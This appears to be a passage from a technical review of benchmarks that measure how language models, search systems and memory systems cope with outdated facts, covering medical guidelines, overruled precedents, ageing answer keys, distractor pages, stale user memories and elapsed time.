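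A model's stated cutoff date still gives some information about its training data. Nakshatri and colleagues used a method that estimates whether a text was in a model's training data, and found that the estimates differed consistently between documents from before and after Llama-3.1-8B's stated cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025) argues that users need to know the earliest probable cutoff, because a single declared date is hard to interpret.

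Anyone with a set of dated questions can roughly estimate a model's cutoff by grouping the questions by the month in which the answer changed and looking for the point at which the model stops giving the new answers. Each question should state the date it asks about. Otherwise, a model that knows about the change but defaults to the old answer will seem to have an earlier cutoff than it does. Setting aside facts that changed in the year before the stated cutoff is also safer, because an outdated answer to one of those could come from missing data or poor recall.

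### Medical knowledge

Medicine suits these tests because medical organizations publish dated revisions of their advice. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) uses 16,501 questions based on reviews by Cochrane, an organization that summarizes medical research and updates its conclusions. Each question has the verdict "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". For 512 of the questions, the verdict had changed over time.

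Eight models were asked to give a verdict on these 512 questions from memory. The share of replies that matched the outdated verdict ranged from 32% for OLMo 2 to 41% for DeepSeek-V3.

These figures are weaker evidence of outdated memory than they seem. There are only three possible verdicts, so a model that guesses at random would match the outdated one about 33% of the time. The outdated verdict was "not enough information" for 237 of the 512 questions, so a cautious model that always gave that reply would have an outdated rate of 46%, even if it remembered none of the reviews.

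Vladika and colleagues also read many of the models' explanations and found that they often cited old reviews, which is better evidence that the answers were outdated rather than fabricated. They searched OLMo 2's training data for the reviews' titles and found that older reviews appeared more often, which may help explain why models learn old answers better.

Guan and colleagues avoided the problem of guessing by adding wrong options that had never been recommended. They compared successive guidelines from the same organization and used language models to find the differences and write 721 questions. Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible distractors and "I don't know". These are some of the results:

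| Model | Current | Outdated | Either distractor | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 15% | 3% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 8% | 2% | 37% |
| MedGemma-27B | 54% | 16% | 6% | 24% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54% | 27% | 16% | 4% |

MedGemma-27B and Llama-3.2-3B had the same accuracy, but Llama chose a wrong recommendation 43% of the time, compared with 22% for MedGemma, which often gave a "don't know" answer instead. The remaining replies were invalid.

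If a model picked at random among the three wrong recommendations, a third of its wrong choices would be outdated. The actual share was 84% for GPT-5 and 63% for Llama-3.2-3B. So the models probably remembered some of the old advice, although a real recommendation may also look more convincing than a distractor that a language model invented.

The researchers then changed the year in the question so that the older recommendation became the right answer. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level for current guidelines. The researchers suggest that the models may have lost the older advice. It is also possible that the models retained it but gave little weight to the year. Knowing what share of the wrong answers gave the newer recommendation would help to distinguish these explanations.

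In their strictest test, Guan and colleagues asked models whether the old and new recommendations each agreed with the latest guideline as of every year from 2000 to 2026. They checked whether the answers switched in the year the guideline changed. The reported percentages correspond to GPT-5 getting two of 55 cases right.

This makes GPT-5 look worse than it probably is. Each case needs 54 answers, so if a model were right 95% of the time and its errors were independent, only about 6% of its cases would be free of mistakes. The expected pattern also wrongly requires a "yes" to the old recommendation in every year before the change, including years before the older guideline existed.

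### Overruled precedents

Courts sometimes overrule their earlier decisions, so lawyers need to know whether a precedent still stands. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, used 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which a later decision explicitly overruled an earlier one. They gave five models the full text of the later opinion and set three tasks:

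| Task | Right answer | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the overruled case or cases | Varies | 71% | 73% |
| Did the later case overrule the earlier one? | Always "true" | 75% | 42% |
| Did the earlier case overrule the later one? | Always "false" | 100% | 100% |

This mainly tests reading, because the opinion contains the answer. *LegalBench* (2023) has a similar task, in which a model decides whether a supplied excerpt overrules a previous decision. Neither task shows whether a model would cite an overruled case from memory.

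Every question within a yes-or-no task in the study has the same right answer, so a model that always replied "false" would score 100% on the last task. A memory test could avoid this by mixing overruled precedents with ones that still stand. An accuracy score alone also would not show how the models failed. On the middle task, 131 of Gemini's 136 failures were replies of "unknown", while GPT-5 wrongly replied "false" 55 times and "unknown" 3 times.

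GPT-5 named the right cases for 82% of the decisions since 1954 but for only 6 of the 17 decisions before 1882. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to old-fashioned legal language. But modern overrulings are also discussed more often, so GPT-5 may have recalled some of those answers instead of finding them in the opinions. Asking the same questions without the opinions would show how many it can answer from memory.

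Ahmed and colleagues came closer to testing memory, because they first asked models their questions about law and other fields without providing any document. GPT-5.5 gave the current answer to 92% to 100% of the questions they tried, depending on the field.

### When the answer key goes out of date

The biggest weakness of these tests is that their answer keys also go out of date, as TruthfulQA's did on cannabis in Thailand. A test whose record of popes ended in April 2025 would even label "Leo XIV" as fabricated.

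Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, studied this problem in five widely used question sets from 2017 to 2023. One set, released in 2023, still gives China as the world's most populous country, although India has overtaken it. The researchers picked out the questions whose answers can change, searched the web for current answers in July 2025, and compared these with the old keys and with the replies of eight models. They used three measures:

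- drift = share of questions whose key differs from the current answer
- misleading rate = share of questions for which the model gives the current answer but the key marks it wrong
- alignment gap = share of replies that match the current answer − share that match the key

Drift ranged from 24% to 64% across the five sets. The misleading rate ranged from 8% to 24% and was highest for GPT-4o-mini. About 70% of the alignment gaps were positive, meaning the model agreed with the current answers more often than with the keys.

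The alignment gap can hide errors because replies that match both answers cancel out:

alignment gap = misleading rate − share of replies that match only the old key

If the answer key wrongly rejects 10% of a model's replies and wrongly accepts another 10%, the gap between measured and true accuracy is 0, even though a fifth of the scores are wrong.

The problem is real, but some of the numbers are doubtful. BoolQ, the set with a drift of 64%, consists of yes-or-no questions, so random answers would disagree with its key only about half the time. Either an unusually large share of its answers reversed or the comparison was faulty. Human reviewers also judged that about 10% of a sample of the search results did not accurately reflect the evidence found.

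A reply can count toward the misleading rate only if the answer key is out of date, so the rate shouldn't exceed the drift. On the Natural Questions set, drift was 24.2% and GPT-4o-mini's misleading rate was 24.1%. To reach that rate, the model would have had to give the current answer to nearly every question whose answer had changed, which is unlikely for a small model from 2024 working from memory. Jiang and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to extract the "current" answers from the search results, so the replies may have matched those answers partly because the same model produced both.

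They suggest that old answer keys penalize newer models more, but their results don't show a clear trend. On the trivia set, the misleading rate was 15% for Llama 2 from 2023 and 9% for Llama 3.2 from late 2024. A more accurate model should have a higher misleading rate whatever its age, because it gives more current answers that an old key marks wrong.

Researchers have three main ways to deal with an ageing key, and each gives something up:

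| Remedy | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dated snapshot | Everyone can repeat the same test | The key describes an increasingly distant past |
| Key refreshed from live data | The key can follow the world | Searches add errors, and scores from different months aren't comparable |
| Questions limited to a stated year | A correct key stays correct | The test doesn't show how a model answers undated questions |

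Phan and Nguyen's answer key describes Vietnam on July 1, 2025, and part of it is already out of date. Three provinces became centrally run cities in 2026, and some communes became wards, so four questions have answers that are correct only for the original date. Phan and Nguyen plan to publish new versions and leave the old ones unchanged, as Ahmed and colleagues do with their collection. Another drawback of a fixed set of public questions is that later models may have seen the answers in training.

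Live data can keep a test current with less work. *EvoWiki* (2024) uses adjustable dates to sort facts into stable and changed ones, so a program can rebuild the set for a newer model. However, people still need to check a sample, because Jiang and colleagues found errors in their own search results. If a model's score drops from one version to the next, the tester also has to find out whether the model or the questions changed.

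Stating the year in a test question is the most complete way to keep its answer from going out of date, but the test then leaves out the case that matters most to users, who rarely include a date in their questions. If every question had stated the date, several of the models in Phan and Nguyen's study would have scored perfectly, and the test would have missed the outdated answers they gave to undated questions.

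A tester who keeps a full history of each fact can combine these methods. When a fact changes, they add a new entry and keep the old ones. If they also store each reply with its date, they can score it against the answer that was right on that day, and correct the score later if an entry turns out to be missing. They can also ask each question with and without a year. Someone still has to maintain the record, and the newest entry, which is needed to score questions about the present, is the most likely to be missing.

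## Testing search and memory systems

A model that can search or read stored notes can fail in more ways than a model that answers from memory. It may search for the wrong thing, search well but get no useful page, or find the right page but rely on a different one. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish these failures, although each needs a different repair. Hu and colleagues built a diagnostic program, TREKTrace, to find which stage failed.

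### Finding the stage that failed

TREKTrace starts with a question that a system answered wrongly. It needs the correct answer, the pages that establish it, and a log of the system's searches and results. People first check the answer key and the grading, because if either is at fault there may be no failure to explain. The program then works through these steps:

1. It checks whether the search returned the needed pages. If their addresses aren't in the log, a language model looks for the same information in the pages that are.
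2. If the information is missing, a language model judges whether the queries asked about the right subject, date and fact. Poor queries explain the gap themselves. If the queries were good, retrieval failed.
3. The original model answers again from the needed pages alone. If it is still wrong, it misread them.
4. If it is right, it answers once more with the other retrieved pages added. A wrong answer now means that those pages distracted it.

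The reruns go ahead even when the search failed, with the missing pages supplied, so one wrong answer can get two labels.

One of the paper's examples concerns the record for most Grammy awards for Album of the Year. Engineers share in that award. Serban Ghenea, who mixes records, was tied with Tom Coyne at four wins each until February 2024 and has held the record alone since then. Suppose a user asks in 2026 who holds the record, and the system gives the outdated answer "Ghenea and Coyne". These invented results show how the diagnosis would work:

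| What the log and reruns show | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| The only query asked for the record "as of 2022", and no later page came back | Bad query |
| The queries were good, but every page returned was from before February 2024 | Failed retrieval |
| The search found a current list of winners, but the model miscounts even with that list alone | Misreading |
| The model is right with the list alone, but names both men when an article from 2022 is added | Distraction |
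| The model is right both times | The error did not recur |

Two reviewers checked TREKTrace's labels for 94 errors and nearly always agreed with them (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). The reviewers followed the same decision rules as the program, so their agreement mainly shows that the program applies those rules correctly.

The rules are less certain to find the true cause, because each rerun happens only once. Suppose a model gets a question right half the time, whatever pages it sees. After an initial wrong answer, TREKTrace would attribute the error to misreading 50% of the time and to distraction 25%, even though the extra pages had no effect. Repeating each rerun several times would guard against this.

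### Errors after a successful search

Hu and colleagues used TREKTrace on TREKBench-Wild, a set of 144 questions with fast-changing answers taken from three existing collections. GPT-5.4 answered 48.6% correctly from memory and 70.1% with search. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 34.0% to 64.6% with search.

Most of the remaining failures came after the search. For GPT-5.4, 88.9% of the diagnosed errors involved misreading or distraction, and 27.8% involved a bad query or failed retrieval. The figures for Gemini were 100% and 23.1%. They add up to more than 100% because an error can have two labels. Distraction by conflicting pages was the main problem, though misreading became more common on harder questions.

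These percentages are based on few errors. The paper doesn't give the counts alongside them, but the percentages and significance tests fit 18 diagnosed errors for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini. The accuracy scores imply 43 and 51 wrong answers, so about 25 for each model seem to have been excluded because the answer key or the grading was wrong. If so, more than half of GPT-5.4's recorded errors were not clear failures of the system, and its real accuracy could be as high as 88%.

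Old answer keys probably explain most of this. Of the errors the researchers found in the keys, 76% were answers that had since changed, and 10% were answers that the cited page no longer supported.

Search quality still matters a great deal. GPT-5.4 reached 70.1% with OpenAI's own search tool but only 36% to 43% with three others, below its score from memory. The much weaker Qwen3.8-27B improved with all four tools. GPT-5.4 may have been more vulnerable because it could answer more questions from memory, which left more correct answers for bad pages to overturn. Outdated documents had this effect in the experiments by Ahmed and colleagues. The finding that most errors come after retrieval therefore applies to leading models with a good search tool, and may not hold for a company's assistant with a mediocre one.

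### Three kinds of misleading page

Live search results change from day to day, which makes experiments hard to repeat. For TREKBench-Ctrl, Hu and colleagues gave each of the same 144 questions a fixed set of pages, including the ones needed for the answer and up to 20 distractors. A distractor is a document that looks relevant but supports a wrong answer. For the Grammy question, the kinds are:

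- Outdated: an article from before February 2024 that reports the tie.
- Wrong scope: a page from 2026 that says Taylor Swift has the most wins among artists. This is true, but the question wasn't limited to artists, so "Taylor Swift" would be a mismatched answer.
- Untrustworthy: an old article about the tie with a false 2026 date, or a page with the invented claim that John Hanes has six wins.

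The table shows how often three models were right when they answered directly from the pages supplied:

| Pages supplied | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed pages only | 70.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
| Outdated pages added | 64.6% | 63.9% | 56.8% |
| Outdated and wrong-scope pages added | 55.6% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| All three kinds added, web addresses shown | 43.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% |
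| All three kinds added, web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

Each version had a similar number of distractors, so the differences seem to depend on the kind of distractor. In a smaller test with only outdated pages, GPT-5.4-mini did about as well with 20 pages as with 5.

The evidence that wrong-scope pages do more harm than outdated ones is modest. Mixing in wrong-scope pages lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score by another 9 points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 16.7), but lowered Qwen's by only another 2.

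Untrustworthy pages lowered accuracy much more, but the test was also harsher than an ordinary search. About half of the distractors were fakes. Some of the fakes had forged recent dates, and the prompt told the models to choose the latest of any conflicting values, so a model could give a wrong answer by following the prompt. The fakes had obviously suspicious web addresses, and hiding these lowered accuracy by another 6 to 9 points.

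Asking a model to decide which pages to keep before it answers helped against the fakes. With addresses shown, this raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6%. It didn't help against genuine pages, where accuracy was 52.8% with this filter and 55.6% without.

### Why the newest page can be enough to pass

In two earlier collections, HoH and LongSeal, nearly all the distractors are older than the page with the right answer. A program could pass such a test by always choosing the newest page, without checking whether it answers the question. On the Grammy question, this rule works if the other pages are all old articles about the tie, but fails once the 2026 page about Taylor Swift is added. A test therefore needs distractors both older and newer than the right page.

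*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is still useful for measuring the harm that one old passage can do. Its questions are about facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024, such as the basketball player Russell Westbrook's move from the Los Angeles Clippers to the Denver Nuggets. A small language model discarded edits that hadn't altered a fact. For each remaining change, other models wrote and checked a question with an old and a new answer. The final set has 96,124 questions, with 219,463 current and old documents to search.

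In one comparison, models received seven passages. One had the current answer and the other six were related to the question but didn't answer it. The researchers then replaced one of those six with an outdated passage:

| Model | Right, no outdated passage | Right, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93% | 80% | 5% | 16% |
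| Llama-3.1-8B | 87% | 70% | 6% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75% | 54% | 5% | 21% |

In the remaining cases, the model's answer expressed uncertainty. The models could have solved the test by following the prompt's instruction to prefer current information, since every passage had a date, but they often failed to do so.

Some of the errors depended on the order of the passages. With only two passages, one current and one outdated, Llama-3.1-70B was right 90% of the time when the current one came first and 75% when it came second. Qwen2.5-7B did better when the current passage came second, with 70% right compared with 42% when it came first.

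Ouyang and colleagues also tried making the search favor newer documents. The share of searches with an outdated document in the first five results fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with the current document also fell, from 87% to 70%.

These models are from 2024, and outdated pages seem to affect newer ones less. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell by only about 6 points when it was given up to 20 outdated pages, though it was tested on different questions.

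### Memories that later events invalidate

An assistant often has to infer that a note about its user is out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 400 scenarios. In one, a user mentions cycling to work every day and months later asks how to recover from a broken leg, without ever saying that they have stopped cycling. Both remarks are scattered among unrelated conversations in a history that can run to 150,000 tokens.

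Half of the scenarios involve a direct change, as when a user who lives in Seattle sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. The others involve a knock-on change, where one fact affects another, as when a broken leg affects a user's commute.

Each scenario comes with three questions. One asks directly about the old fact, another takes it for granted, and the third requests help that depends on the new situation. The project's own results page, *STALE and CUP-Mem*, adds scores for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest Claude model it listed in May 2026. Averaged over both kinds of change, the results include:

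| Question type | Example | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | CUPMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Does the user still cycle to work? | 80.5% | 35.8% | 22.0% | 90.0% |
| False premise | The user rides every day, so how should they maintain the bike? | 22.0% | 9.5% | 2.0% | 76.5% |
| Practical | Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | 63.0% | 39.5% | 23.0% | 37.5% |
| All three | | 55.2% | 28.3% | 15.7% | 68.0% |

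Gemini's 55.2% was the best score of any model reading the full history. CUPMem, a prototype memory system by the same researchers, scored higher using the old GPT-4o-mini, which scored 8.7% without CUPMem. When a new message arrives, CUPMem decides whether each related note still holds, and it doesn't use outdated notes as current facts. But it did worse than Gemini on the practical questions, so identifying outdated notes wasn't always enough to produce suitable advice.

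The false-premise scores probably make the models look worse than they are. The request about the bike comes after the injury, so a model could reasonably conclude that the leg has healed. Some of the inferences are also uncertain. One scenario treats a scorpion in the user's boot as proof that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could have found it on vacation. Still, Gemini did far worse on questions that assumed the old fact than on direct questions about it, which suggests that the wording misled it.

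As with search, many of the failures came after the system had found the right information. LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems tested, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the false-premise questions but failed on 99% of them. The problem began when LightMem stored the new evidence. It retrieved the matching old note among its top three results in 60.5% of cases, but marked only 3.3% of those notes as needing an update.

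Evidence on newer models is sparse. In *MEME*, six memory systems averaged 2.9% on knock-on changes and 1.4% on answers that had become uncertain. Most stronger models didn't close the gap. The main exception was an agent that kept its notes in files and used Claude Opus 4.7. Genies' *When Memory Spans Months* describes a test of memories that change over weeks and months, with spot checks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, and calls the overall results "humbling". *TRACE* (2026) reran CUPMem with a Qwen model on some of STALE's knock-on scenarios. CUPMem averaged 81.7% on one group of 20 scenarios, so its success doesn't seem to depend on GPT-4o-mini.

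Memories can also be mismatched. A user may drink coffee at work and tea at home, and an assistant that replaces the first note with the second loses a correct memory. *EMIR²* (2026) reports scores on MemConflict, which tests changed memories and condition-dependent ones separately. Among the six existing systems it lists, LangMem did best on changed memories (50%) but worst on condition-dependent ones (16%). MemOS scored 38% on changed memories and 84% on condition-dependent ones. Replacing old notes too readily would produce LangMem's pattern, but the scores alone don't establish the cause.

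### Storing, finding and using a memory

A memory system can fail when it stores a fact, when it searches its notes or when the model reads them. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tests these stages with 892 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for. The system receives the old and new statements in order, then a question about the present.

On the 468 facts used for the final results, an ordinary similarity search put an outdated statement first 53% of the time and the current one first 46% of the time. Sorting the two closest matches by date put the current statement first 93% of the time. But when the models answered from the top five results, the sorting lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 56% to 33% and raised GLM-4.6's only from 61% to 68%.

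To find out why, Murshed compared two systems that returned the same statement first for every question. One had deleted the older versions of each fact and the other had kept them. Qwen was right 98% of the time with the first system and 33% with the second, so the older versions caused the difference. When the year appeared beside each statement, Qwen reached 98% with both.

Dates helped much more here than in the experiment where Ahmed and colleagues showed models one document on two dates, probably because Qwen could see both versions and only had to pick the later one.

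Tests of existing memory systems on 150 facts show why each stage needs its own score. Graphiti marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as no longer valid, but its default search did not use those marks and ranked the current statement first only 35% of the time. When Murshed made the search rank valid facts first, using the information Graphiti had already stored, this rose to 83%, and final-answer accuracy rose from 59% to 89%.

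Memory tests, like search tests, can give high scores to systems that simply return the newest record. In StaleBench's basic version, a rule that returns the latest statement containing the subject's name is right 99.6% of the time. *TEPA* (2026) reports a similar result on another test, where keeping only the last value tied for the best score, at 89%.

StaleBench is harder when later statements shorten names, for instance from "Marcelo Ebrard" to "Ebrard". A system that matched full names and kept only the latest statement then scored 17% instead of 97%, because it no longer linked statements about the same person.

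### When an old value returns

Preferring the newest record can also go wrong when an old value reappears. Britain's VAT rate, for instance, returned to 17.5% in 2010 after being cut to 15%. A memory system that followed these changes would record 17.5%, 15% and 17.5%, but it would record the same sequence if it reopened a 2007 page in mid-2009, when the rate was still 15%.

*When Old Facts Return* (Yadav, 2026) uses this kind of case to prove a limit on memory systems. A system that receives only the values and their order of arrival must give the same answer in both cases. The correct answers differ, so it must get one wrong. A more capable model wouldn't help, because the necessary information is missing.

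Yadav then tested the rereading case on 130 changes taken from software fixes. A memory system that replaced old values with new ones got 98.5% of the questions right. After it reread all the old statements, it restored the old values and accuracy fell to 10.8%. A rule against restoring replaced values raised accuracy to 97.7%.

The same rule would fail if an old value really returned. For example, it would have kept Britain's VAT rate at 15% in 2010. Yadav acknowledges this drawback but didn't measure it, and tested the rule only on the cases that had exposed the problem. A fairer test would mix rereadings with real reversals and score them separately.

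A system needs evidence that a change took place, such as an official notice with an effective date. Recording when a source was published, as well as when the system read it, would also help. The publication date would show that the page from 2007 was older than the change to 15%, but it wouldn't help with a new blog post that repeats an old rule.

### Whether models notice elapsed time

Information can also go out of date within a single conversation. Suppose an assistant looks up a share price, and the user comes back three hours later and asks whether they can afford ten shares. The assistant should check the price again. If the question were about the radius of the Earth, it could use the earlier result.

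Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested this with TicToc, a set of 1,864 conversations based on 76 scenarios. Each conversation has three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. At least five people judged whether the assistant should look the information up again or answer directly, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference. They scored the models as follows:

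alignment = ½ × (share of needed lookups attempted + share of unneeded lookups avoided)

A model that always looks things up scores 100% on the first part and 0% on the second, for an alignment of 50%, the same as guessing.

Without timestamps, nothing in the text showed how long the user had been away, and the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. The timestamps made most models look things up more often, whether or not it was necessary, but didn't make them much better at judging when to check.

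One cause may be that the models rarely consider time in their written reasoning. Fewer than 4% of the Qwen3 models' reasoning texts contained a timestamp, and at most 16% contained a general word about time, such as "date" or "hour". A reminder to consider elapsed time had little effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models.

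Training worked better. Cheng and colleagues used the human preferences for some of the scenarios to train several open models of up to 8 billion parameters, and all of the models improved greatly on the remaining scenarios. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not describe current assistants.
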